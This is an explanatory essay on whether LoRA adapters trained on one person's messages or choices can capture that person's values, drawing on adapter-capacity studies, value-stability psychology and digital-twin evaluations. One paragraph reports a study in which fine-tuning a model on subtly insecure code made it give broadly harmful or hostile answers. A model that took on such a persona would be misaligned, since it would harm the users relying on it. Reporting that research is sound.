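# Can a LoRA trained on one person's writing or choices capture their values?

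## What is a LoRA adapter, and what would it mean for one to hold a person's values?

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes how a large language model behaves by training a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter, and adding them to the numbers the model already has. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in *LoRA* (2021) as a way to fit one large model to many separate tasks with less computing than full retraining. More recently, some people have proposed training an adapter on one person's emails, essays, messages or recorded decisions, so that the model would answer, write or even act in that person's place. A model meant to answer as a particular person would is called a digital twin, whether its makers train it on that person's data or only describe the person to it.

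Such a twin might capture the person's values, or only their turns of phrase and routines. Few researchers have trained one adapter per person and then tested for values. Most of what researchers know about LoRA comes from adapters trained on tasks, so we can only infer that it applies to a personal adapter (one trained on a single person's data).

### How an adapter changes a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes those probabilities by passing lists of numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by several large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Developers set these weights in pretraining, which trains the model to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text and produces the base model.

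Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen body of text. The training procedure nudges the weights so as to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ log₂ p(next token, given everything before it)

The sum runs over the tokens of the training text. Suppose that text includes a woman's reply of "no" to an offer of an evening shift. If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.2, that token adds about 2.3 bits to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only about 0.3 bits. Her reason for refusing affects the loss only if she wrote it down. A recorded choice works the same way once someone describes the situation in text and adds the chosen option as the continuation.

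Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank, a small whole number chosen before training, and α is a fixed scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r is 8, A reduces the 4,096 input numbers to eight, and B maps those eight to 4,096 outputs. So in each matrix it modifies, the adapter can respond to only eight directions in the input and change the output along only eight directions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first and changes during training.

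The saving is large. Take a model of 7 billion weights with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and adapt two matrices per layer, the "query" and "value" matrices of the attention block, which draws information from earlier tokens. (That "value" is a technical label with no connection to anyone's values.) The formula that Hu and colleagues give for the number of trained weights is 2 × matrices × width × rank:

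2 × 64 × 4,096 × 8 = 4,194,304

So the adapter has about 4.19 million trained numbers, or 0.06% of the model. At two bytes each, they take up about 8 megabytes.

### Training a person in, or describing them in the prompt

There are easier ways to make a model answer as someone than training an adapter, and *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes the usual ones. A developer can paste the person's whole history into the prompt, use retrieval to add only the few items relevant to the current question, or have a model write a short profile of the person and add that. These methods don't change the weights, so the model stops answering as the person if the developer deletes the text. Training an adapter for each person takes repeated passes through their history, but afterward the model no longer needs the text in the prompt. The methods can also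 be combined. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) includes versions that use a personal adapter alongside a retrieved record or a written profile.

Retrieval and training seem to carry over different things. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared the two on the same histories, using true personal adapters, but did not test for values. For 50 writers of short fiction, the adapter made each token of the writer's unseen text about 1.6 times as probable as the base model did, while retrieval barely helped. Retrieval did better on factual questions about 50 invented users. When Deng asked about something the user had never mentioned, the retrieval system correctly reported that it was absent 99% of the time. The adapted model did so only 9% of the time and otherwise tended to make up an answer. An explicit instruction to abstain raised its rate of correct reports to 53%. The adapter's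 gain in style vanished when Deng switched from a Qwen base model to Llama-3.1-8B.

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, last revised in June 2026, makes the fullest argument for training a model's weights to emulate a particular person. It proposes a "guardian angel", a digital twin that would emulate one user's personality, values and preferences instead of a chatbot's all-purpose assistant character. The twin would train on the user's emails, chat logs and past sessions, and keep training as new material arrives. When uncertain, it would ask the user and train on the answer. It would supervise large numbers of other AI agents and screen incoming messages for scams and manipulation, leaving the user to decide what is worth doing. Gwern holds that such a model would by definition be its user's ally.

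Gwern has several objections to prompting. A context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is too small to hold a lifetime of reading and correspondence. Retrieval misses whatever nobody thought to search for. A prompt mostly selects among behaviours the model learned in earlier training, and chatbot training has narrowed that range. A correction made in a prompt is lost when the session ends, so the user has to make it again.

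Gwern concedes in the essay that fine-tuning on a text often teaches a model less than putting the same text in a prompt, because next-token training can lead the model to memorise each passage separately. Gwern's remedy is to enrich the data with paraphrases, questions and answers, and commentary on what a given remark meant. For values, this means that a person's reasons could be stated explicitly in the training text and still not affect how the adapted model answers a new question.

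As a first test, Gwern plans a "Gwern Branwen Transformer", a model of under 100 billion weights fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of Gwern's own text, including over a million chat messages. It would first be scored on how well it predicts recent comments held out of the training data. LoRA has only a modest part in the plan. Gwern expects it to do about as well as full fine-tuning at the start but to run out of capacity later.

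Thinking Machines Lab, a company that builds tools for customising models, took up the idea in July 2026 in *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. The statement argues that a handful of companies now decide the values of everyone's AI, and that people should be able to shape models of their own. It says this requires users' values to "be encoded in the model weights", because a prompt changes surface properties but leaves deeper habits as they were. The statement offers no experiment in support, and the company has a commercial interest in people training weights. Deng's adapters also give the claim little support, since they most reliably changed style, which is a surface property.

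### How much an adapter can hold

Comparisons with full fine-tuning mostly suggest that 4 million numbers are enough to hold something as rich as a person, at least for ordinary amounts of data. Hu and colleagues trained adapters of 4.7 million numbers on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The adapters scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning, and 91.7% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 89.5%. Rank 1 did nearly as well as rank 64. The researchers suggest that the base model already has most of the ability, so the change it needs is simple. They did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and said it would probably fall short on one in a language missing from pretraining.

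Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, tested ranks from 1 to 512 and found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the adapter covers all the layers. It is especially important to cover the MLP blocks, which transform each position in the text separately and contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention blocks alone did worse, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. Other comparisons found full fine-tuning slightly better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews several of them. One, which used the same training procedure for both methods and 10 to 20 repeat runs, found LoRA 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. A gap of that size is probably less of a problem for a digital twin than its other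 limitations.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) also measures capacity directly, by training adapters on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern to learn, so an adapter can only learn to predict them by memorizing them. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight on a very small model, and at least 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen models of up to 1.5 billion weights. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that the amount an adapter can memorize grows with its rank and then levels off.

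At 2 bits per weight, the 4.19 million weights in the adapter above can hold roughly 8.4 million bits. Thinking Machines estimates that storing ordinary text outright takes around 1 bit per token, so the adapter could store about 8 million tokens, or perhaps sixty novels. Its true capacity may well be lower because it modifies only attention matrices, where Tan and colleagues got just 0.53 bits per weight on one Qwen model. At that rate, it could store about 2 million tokens, which is still more than many people's saved messages would fill. Gwern's gigabyte, however, is something like 250 million tokens, around three times what a much larger adapter (rank 16, on every layer of the same model) could store.

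An adapter has ample room to store the details of most people's writing or choices, so its small size does not force it to discard them and keep only what the person values. When Tan and colleagues planted eight-digit identification numbers in the training data for a different task, an adapter given ordinary supervised training stored 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in each number that appeared four times. The same procedure can also teach a general skill while storing very little about the examples. Training an adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions raised accuracy on unseen sums from 77% to about 95%, but the adapter retained only about 193 bits specific to the examples, less than a tenth of a bit per sum. They distinguished memorization from general skill by measuring how much better the adapter predicted its training answers than comparable answers it had not been trained on.

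A small change to a model can have a deep effect. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 numbers raised an 8-billion-weight model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers. Supervised training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same result. The model presumably had the ability already and needed only a small change to use it. Something similar could hold for values if the base model has learned from its training text what it is like to put family before work, and if Gwern is right that people differ along rather few dimensions. Nobody has shown this for a personal adapter.

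The same data can also produce different kinds of change at different ranks. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on computer code with hidden security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to code. At rank 1, 10.4% of its answers were broadly harmful or hostile. At rank 64, only 1.3% were, though the model wrote insecure code somewhat more often than at rank 1. In this model, the lower rank went with a broad shift in character and the higher rank with a narrower skill. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights didn't show this pattern, and their rate of harmful or hostile answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Rank matters, but it isn't enough to predict whether an adapter will learn a person's values or only surface habits such as punctuation.

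### The person who turns down overtime

Suppose a hospital pharmacist's manager has texted her forty offers of an extra evening shift over two years, and she has refused thirty-six. Someone trains a personal adapter on her messages, and the adapted model refuses such offers about nine times in ten. What has the adapter encoded?

The adapter may have encoded a value, meaning a lasting priority that guides a person's choices across different situations and that she would stand by on reflection. If a woman puts evenings with her children above extra income, that priority should affect her choices even when nobody mentions overtime. She would turn down a better-paid job with a long commute, but she might happily work a Saturday when the children are away with their father. An adapter that had encoded the value would help the model predict both choices, though neither looks much like the training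 messages.

Perhaps she has a habit, a regular response tied to a familiar situation. The manager always texts at five o'clock on the day itself, when she is tired and has her coat on, and she says no. If asked a week ahead, she would often say yes. An adapter that had encoded this habit would keep refusing anything like a five o'clock text, and would be little help in predicting what she does about the commute.

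Style is how she expresses a given content. She turns down a shift with "sorry cant tonight x", using no capitals and giving no reasons. An adapter can reproduce this style perfectly while the decision comes from the base model. If you tell the model to accept the shift, it will accept in the same clipped way.

Finally, the adapter may have stored content, meaning the topics, facts and opinions in her messages. For example, she may have mentioned that her daughter swims on Thursdays and that the last bus leaves at 6.40. A model that had memorised the bus timetable could refuse every evening shift because of it, even after she had bought a car and no longer needed the bus.

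The 36 refusals out of 40 form a decision pattern, which is a mapping from situations to choices, whatever causes it. A value could cause this pattern, but so could a habit or a practical constraint such as a bus schedule. A single adapter could also encode a bit of everything, from reasons to spelling, because the matrix product BA has no separate parts for them.

An adapter is only a difference from a base model. If the base model, told just that it is answering for a pharmacist with two children, would already refuse nine offers in ten, training has almost nothing to correct about refusals. The adapted model would get her refusals right even though the adapter might contain nothing about them. So the adapted model's answers show little about what the adapter holds until someone compares them with the base model's. Saying that an adapter holds a value means roughly that adding it moves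 the model's choices towards the person's own in situations that involve the same priority as the training data but differ in wording, facts and setting, and that the person would endorse the result.

### Predicting, expressing and acting on a value

Even then, a model can do several things with a person's values. One is to predict her choices. Asked whether the pharmacist will take Thursday's shift, the model answers that she won't. Her employer's scheduling software might make the same prediction and use it to work out the smallest bonus that would change her mind. The software would then be working against her priorities, even though it represented them accurately.

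A model can also express the value by writing in her voice that evenings at home matter more to her than money. This is easy for a language model, which can write the same thing for a fictional character.

Acting on the value is more demanding. Given control of her calendar and inbox, the model would have to turn down the shift and keep Thursday evening clear when another errand came up, without being reminded what she cares about. Training on her messages rewards prediction directly, and it also trains expression because the model uses its predictions to write. The training data includes action only where her messages record what she did.

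Gwern remarks of present chatbots that an AI can understand without caring. The guardian angel proposal nevertheless moves quickly from understanding to caring. In it, the trained model can predict what its user would say and write like them, and "thus" it can plan and evaluate by their values. How much this step matters depends on the model's job. A twin that fills in surveys only needs to predict what its user would say, and a ghostwriter needs to express it. A guardian angel with access to someone's email and bank account has to act, often in situations its user has never faced. If it mistakes a habit for a value, the pharmacist could lose a job she would have wanted.

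## Are a person's values stable enough to be captured?

A personal adapter trained on the last two years of someone's messages can stand in for them next year only if whatever guided those messages still guides them. Psychologists have argued for decades over how much people's values change and how much a person's lasting characteristics explain their behavior. Their evidence comes mostly from questionnaires and observation. In the studies that used language models, researchers prompted the models with a person's answers instead of training a personal adapter.

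### Values as a ranking

Psychologists who measure values mostly use a theory by Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that guide people across many situations. His *Basic Human Values* identifies ten that people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power (which includes wealth), security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). Most people call nearly all of these important, so people differ mainly in how they rank them. You learn very little about the pharmacist from knowing that she values her family unless you also know what she would give up for it.

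Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to go together, and opposite values tend to conflict. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition, while benevolence and universalism are opposite power and achievement. A mother who spends the evening with her children instead of working overtime seems to put benevolence above power, unless she wanted the extra pay for them.

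People can still pursue two conflicting values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, as Schwartz explains in *Understanding values* (2022). A record of one kind of decision therefore shows which value a person put first in that setting, and they may put the other first elsewhere.

The circular model of values is only an approximation. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) tested it on pooled data and found that it fitted well in only three of eight clusters. But it still helps describe how people's values change. In the four longitudinal studies in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, people who came to care more about one value also came to care slightly more about its neighbours on the circle and less about its opposites.

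### How much the ranking changes

Researchers measure stability by giving the same people the same questionnaire years apart and comparing the answers in two ways. Rank-order stability means that the people who cared most about a value, such as tradition, still care most about it. Within-person stability means that one person still ranks their values in the same order, such as benevolence above power. A digital twin depends more on within-person stability.

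*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, for twelve years. Rank-order correlations, which measure how well people keep their place relative to one another on a value, averaged 0.53 between successive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their place, and 0 would mean that the earlier survey did not help predict the later one. The correlation between a person's own value priorities at the start and twelve years later averaged 0.61 overall and 0.48 in the youngest generation.

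A correlation of 0.53 after a year or two looks poor, but I would be wrong to blame it all on changing values.

Noise in the answers probably explains most of the shortfall. If the one-year correlation of 0.53 were due to real changes in values, and values kept changing at that rate, the correlation would be near zero after twelve years, but it was 0.44. Noise lowers both figures, so dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly cancels it and suggests that people's underlying rank order correlates at about 0.83 across the extra decade.

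Other studies also find slow change, especially among the young. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people who were in their twenties at the start. Rank-order correlations averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used German surveys spanning 18 and 26 years and found that values kept shifting until about age 40. As people got older, they cared more about other people, security and tradition, and less about status and success. An adapter trained on messages someone wrote at 25 would slowly go out of date, though Gwern's plan to keep training on new material might fix that.

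The values that matter most to a person also seem to be the most stable. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) had 2,875 Australians repeatedly pick the most and least important value from short lists, then do the same two years later. The average correlation between the two rounds was 0.55, compared with 0.75 for personality traits such as sociability. But among people who gave a value high importance (around the 80th percentile), the average rose to 0.77. For wealth, the correlation was 0.92 at that level and 0.25 among those who cared little about it. This is encouraging because a person's top priorities are the most important thing for a digital twin to get right. Caring for people close to you was an exception, which is a problem for the pharmacist's twin. Its stability stayed between 0.50 and 0.62 regardless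 of how much importance people gave it.

Some of the stability in a person's list of values comes from priorities that most people share. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so two strangers' lists will usually look alike. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* reports that over three years, teenagers' full lists correlated at 0.66 on average, but the ways each teenager differed from the typical one correlated at only 0.45. A model could reproduce much of someone's ranking using only what people in general care about.

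### Do traits or situations drive behaviour?

Even if someone's values never changed, they might explain little of what that person does. Walter Mischel raised this problem for personality as a whole in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), where he pointed out that scores on personality questionnaires rarely correlated above 0.30 with anything measured by other means. People who were more conscientious or friendly than others in one setting were often no more so in another. Looking back, Mischel (2009) thought the book had upset psychologists because he had questioned their assumptions and not only their methods.

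One reply was that a correlation of 0.30 is stronger than it seems. Funder (2009), in *Persons, behaviors and situations*, notes that later researchers raised the limit to 0.40, and that correlations in this range let you predict which of two outcomes will occur 65 to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of social psychology's best-known effects of situations on behavior are no larger than this.

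Seymour Epstein and others replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor exam. They averaged behaviour over many situations. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between an average over k situations and an average over k others:

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.71 with ten situations in each average and to 0.91 with forty. So people can have stable overall tendencies even though any one act is hard to predict. The pharmacist's forty replies don't provide this benefit because they all come from one situation. Their average is a good estimate of how she answers her manager's texts, but a poor estimate of how she weighs family against money elsewhere.

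*A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) accepts that averaging a person's behaviour across situations works, but argues that it loses important information. The paper compares the average to a city's climate, which is useful to know but doesn't tell you tomorrow's weather. It argues that what stays the same in a person is often a pattern of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour".

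Their evidence came from a summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers then subtracted the typical behavior in each situation, which left a profile of how each child differed from the others. Each child's profiles from two separate sets of occasions matched to some extent. If traits were all that mattered, the ups and downs in these profiles would be random and would not match. Child 9, for example, was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult warned them, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. That child's two profiles correlated at 0.89, and another child's at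 0.49.

Those two children are examples, and the usual figure may be lower. Funder cites a later analysis in which people's overall tendencies had a stability of about 0.80 and their if–then profiles only about 0.30. Part of the gap is statistical, because a profile is what remains after subtracting everything else, and that remainder also contains most of the noise. Funder also warns that very narrow descriptions explain little. For example, saying that someone has a tendency to dominate business meetings doesn't explain why they dominate them.

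What an adapter should learn depends on which of these views is right. If traits drive behaviour, training should produce a general tendency that makes certain choices more likely in every situation, and text from many parts of a person's life would be the best source. If situations mostly determine behaviour, the adapter can add little, because the base model can already predict how people tend to answer a manager who texts at five o'clock. If Mischel and Shoda are right, the adapter has to learn how the person's behaviour changes with the situation. The pharmacist might refuse when someone in authority asks at short notice, for example, but agree when a colleague is in trouble. Learning this would take many examples of each kind of situation.

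How the adapter represented the situation would also matter. Mischel and Shoda distinguish the outward setting, such as a dining hall, from its psychological features, such as being criticised. Only the psychological features are likely to carry over to new settings. The pharmacist's forty messages don't show whether her refusals depend on the manager's texts or on losing time with her children.

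*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds Mischel and Shoda's theory into a prompted model. It turns people's survey answers into a life story, has a language model consider the story separately in terms of thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and combines the results. This beat retrieval by more than 10% at predicting the same people's other answers in the World Values Survey. But a survey records each answer in a single setting, so the result can't show whether the model had learned anyone's if–then profile.

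### How well values predict behaviour

Measured values predict behaviour about as weakly as Mischel found traits did. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) reviewed studies of the link between moral values and specific acts. The correlations, where there were any, were at most 0.2 to 0.3. Squaring these gives the share of the differences in people's behaviour that values explained, which is 4 to 9% at best. Even this may be too high, because studies that find no link are less likely to be published.

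They argue that a value affects what someone does only if the person notices that it is at stake, weighs it against other values, forms an intention and carries it out. The situation can interfere at every step. They imagine a civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty and so refuses to rush through a friend's permit. If that friend and a stranger were both drowning, the same civil servant would not toss a coin to decide whom to save.

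The link between values and behaviour is stronger for some values and some people. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz found that tradition and stimulation related strongly to matching behaviour, while benevolence, security, conformity and achievement related only marginally. This may be because of social norms. Nearly everyone is expected to look after their family, for example, so people do it whether or not they rank it first. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found stronger links among people who gave a value high importance. In an earlier study that Lake and colleagues describe, valuing tradition correlated at 0.63 with traditional behaviour a year later among those who valued it most, and at 0.22 among those who valued it least. Both studies relied on people's own reports of what they did, which may make the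 link look stronger than it is.

An accurate list of someone's values therefore isn't enough for a digital twin to predict what they will do on a given day, and a twin can predict this well without the list.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

A person may have no settled preference to capture. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this with pairs of gambles, one offering a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. No fixed ranking of the two gambles can produce both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects the result. An adapter trained on such a person's choices would learn the opposite ranking from one trained on their prices.

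*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran several classic experiments with 2,058 Americans and found similar effects. People were more willing to take a risk when the question described the same outcomes as losses rather than gains. They also named higher prices when asked what they would accept than when asked what they would pay.

Not all preferences are constructed at the moment of choice. The pharmacist has been asked about evening shifts forty times and probably doesn't work out her answer afresh. She is more likely to construct a preference when the choice is unfamiliar, such as whether to move her mother into a care home. A guardian angel would have to deal with such choices, and her past messages might contain no answer for it to learn.

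### The retest ceiling

People don't always repeat their own answers, so expecting a model to match them every time would be unfair. Researchers therefore ask people the same questions again later and measure how often their answers agree. This rate is called the retest ceiling. Dividing a model's accuracy by it gives a score relative to the person's own consistency.

Toubia and colleagues repeated their questions about two weeks later. Participants agreed with their earlier answers 81.72% of the time, on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses, and the prompted twins matched those earlier answers with 71.72% accuracy:

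71.72 / 81.72 ≈ 0.88

The researchers report the ratio as 87.67%. Dividing the accuracy, 71.72%, by this ratio gives a ceiling of about 82%.

The twins' score of 88% of the ceiling overstates how much they learned about each person, because random guessing scored 59.17%, which is already 72% of the ceiling. Random guessing scores this high partly because answers earn partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer of 3 can never score below 50%. The twins closed only about 56% of the gap between random guessing and the ceiling.

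The ceiling isn't a strict limit either. Suppose the pharmacist refuses each shift with a probability of 0.9, independently of her other replies. Two of her replies will agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so her retest ceiling is 82%. A model that always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time, or about 110% of the ceiling, without using any information about her reasons. A high ceiling also doesn't show that a preference is settled. Toubia and colleagues gave each participant the same version of every question both times, so someone whose answer depended on the wording could still repeat it.

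A model can even reach a high ratio without any information about the individual. If the pharmacist gives the most common answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and her retest ceiling is 82%, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 80%, or 98% of the ceiling. It is wrong on all 20 questions where her answer is unusual. Something like this happened on one question in *Twin-2K-500*, where about 45% of participants turned down a risky vaccine but only 4% of their twins did. To show that a twin has captured something specific to the pharmacist, its makers would have to compare it with a model based only on how people like her tend to answer, and examine the questions on which she disagrees with them.

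## How much do a person's words and choices reveal about their values?

An adapter can only learn what its training data contain. If nothing the pharmacist writes or does depends on how she ranks money against evenings at home, no training method will recover that ranking, and any ranking her twin gives is a guess based on what people like her usually want. Researchers have mostly studied words by having a language model predict someone's questionnaire answers from their text. They have studied choices more with mathematics and simulations. None of these researchers trained a personal adapter. They either prompted a model with one person's text or trained it on text from many people.

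### Guessing traits and values from text

Most research on what text reveals about its writer concerns personality traits. Psychologists often describe personality using five traits, known as the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (how easily someone becomes anxious or upset). A trait is how a person tends to behave, whereas a value is something they think worth pursuing, so a disorganised person may care a great deal about order. But traits show in ordinary talk, so text that reveals little about someone's traits probably won't reveal much about their values either.

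In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models score people on the Big Five from their words. Participants either said whatever came to mind or kept a daily video diary. The models' scores agreed with participants' self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. Averaging the seven models' scores worked best. The scores also predicted participants' daily behaviour and mental health.

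*Say what's on your mind*, an account of the study from the lead researcher's university, the University of Michigan, reports that more than 160 people took part and that the researchers did not test the models against judgments from friends or family. The comparison with friends and family therefore presumably relies on figures from earlier research.

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person would. Then they repeated the exercise without the posts. On openness, GPT-4's scores with the posts were off by an average of 0.50 points on a scale from 1 to 5, while two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama, were off by only 0.47 without them.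 Scores drawn at random from the general population were off by 0.68.

This is probably because most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25. A model that describes an open-minded person by default will be close for most of them but far off for the rest. GPT-4 was off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and by about 1.1 for the least open quarter.

Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat. If scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, guessing the mean for everyone gives an average error of 0.80σ, while drawing a random score from the same curve gives 1.13σ. So a model can cut the error by 29% without using any information about the individual.

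The posts sometimes helped. They reduced GPT-4's error on agreeableness from 0.69 to 0.60, and Llama's from 1.33 to 0.68. Most of Llama's improvement came from correcting a default that was worse than random draws, which had an error of 0.75.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the models. Wright and colleagues looked at agreement with self-ratings across people, which researchers usually measure with a correlation, while Di Cursi and colleagues measured how far off each score was. A correlation can be respectable even when the individual predictions are hardly better than the average. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, also had GPT models infer the Big Five from Facebook posts, and found an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own scores. If a predictor correlates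 at r with the truth, the best use of it shrinks the typical error by a factor of √(1 − r²):

√(1 − 0.29²) ≈ 0.96

Predictions that correlate at 0.29 with the true values are only about 4% closer to them than guessing the average for everyone. Facebook posts can contain real information about personality, as Peters and Matz found, and still leave a twin close to the population average, as Di Cursi and colleagues found.

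The models differed too. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models in the Facebook study have 7 or 8 billion weights, so Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better. But newer models don't always do well. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini score the personalities of 518 people from interviews averaging about 3,000 words each. The correlations between its scores and people's own ranged from −0.09 to 0.16, depending on the trait and the prompt.

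Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because their participants answered set questions, many of them about stressful events, while Wright and colleagues let people talk freely. Zhu and colleagues' questionnaire was also noisy, with only two questions per trait. They report a reliability of 0.43 for openness, so even a perfect measure of that trait would correlate with people's scores at only about √0.43 ≈ 0.66. This noise could hide a weak relationship, but it can't explain correlations near zero on almost every trait.

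Training helped a lot. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on data from 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest, the correlation reached about 0.70 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, though it stayed slightly below zero for openness. LoRA adapters on two older, smaller models reached at most 0.35. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern. Scoring models agreed better with people's own ratings the more closely researchers fitted them to the task, and prompted models did worst.

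Some of the improvement from training may come from differences between groups of participants, rather than from information about individuals that prompting failed to extract. The participants came from five earlier studies, of groups such as firefighters, first-year students and people with multiple sclerosis, and each study had its own questions. A trained model could recognise a firefighter from the transcript and predict a typical firefighter's score. If the groups differ enough, these predictions would correlate well with the real scores even if the model had learned nothing about the individual. The pooled results can't show how much of the improvement came about this way.

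### What people talk about, and what they don't

CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ*, a Russian report, describes a study by researchers at St Petersburg State University and two partner institutes. They interviewed 645 people and then gave them questionnaires covering 38 measures, including traits, values, moral attitudes and attitudes to possessions. Five language models used the interviews to predict each person's answers.

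The models did best on characteristics that people reveal fairly directly when they talk about themselves, such as religiosity and extraversion. They did worse on less obvious motives, hidden anxiety, hedonism (one of Schwartz's ten values) and ideas about justice. They also rated people too favourably, overestimating kindness and honesty and underestimating materialism, narcissism and readiness to manipulate others.

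A correlation can miss this kind of bias entirely. If a model rates everyone one point too kind, their order and the correlation stay the same. But the bias would matter to anyone relying on a digital twin. The pharmacist's twin might give a little too much weight to her family and too little to money, and turn down a shift she needed to pay the rent.

The pattern makes sense for values in general. A devout woman mentions church when she describes her week, but few people tell an interviewer that they would let a friend down for enough money. People may be franker in private messages than in interviews, but they leave things out there too. If the pharmacist never discusses her debts by text, an adapter trained on her texts can't learn how much they worry her.

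### What choices reveal

Choices seem like firmer evidence than words, since anyone can claim to value honesty. A common way to describe a choice between two options, A and B, is the logistic model:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are how much the person wants options A and B, and b is how consistently they choose the one they want more. If b is 0, they choose at random. If b is large and positive, they almost always choose the one they want more. If b is negative, they tend to choose the one they want less.

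Let A be refusing a shift and B be accepting it. Three very different women would then behave in exactly the same way:

| Description | b | uA − uB | P(refuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefers to stay home, and chooses consistently | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Strongly prefers to stay home, but chooses more erratically | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Would rather work, but tends to act against her own wishes | −1 | −2 | 0.88 |

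In each case b(uA − uB) is 2, so the probability of refusing an offer is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. Each woman would refuse about 35 of 40 offers, so the pharmacist's 36 refusals fit all three descriptions equally well.

Offering her more money wouldn't show which of these women she is. Suppose a bonus brings her refusals down to half. The bonus could have made the shift worth 1 unit more to the woman with b = 2, or 2 units more to the woman with b = 1. The data would also fit an absurd explanation, in which the bonus made the shift worth 2 units less to the woman with b = −1, who dislikes being paid and accepts more often because of it.

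*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if an unlimited supply of choices would be enough to recover the person's goals, or goals that lead to the same behaviour. Under the logistic model, even an unlimited supply of choices wouldn't reveal what someone wants unless the researcher fixes b in advance. Setting b = 1 rules out the perverse woman and makes the difference between the other two a matter of units, like miles and kilometres.

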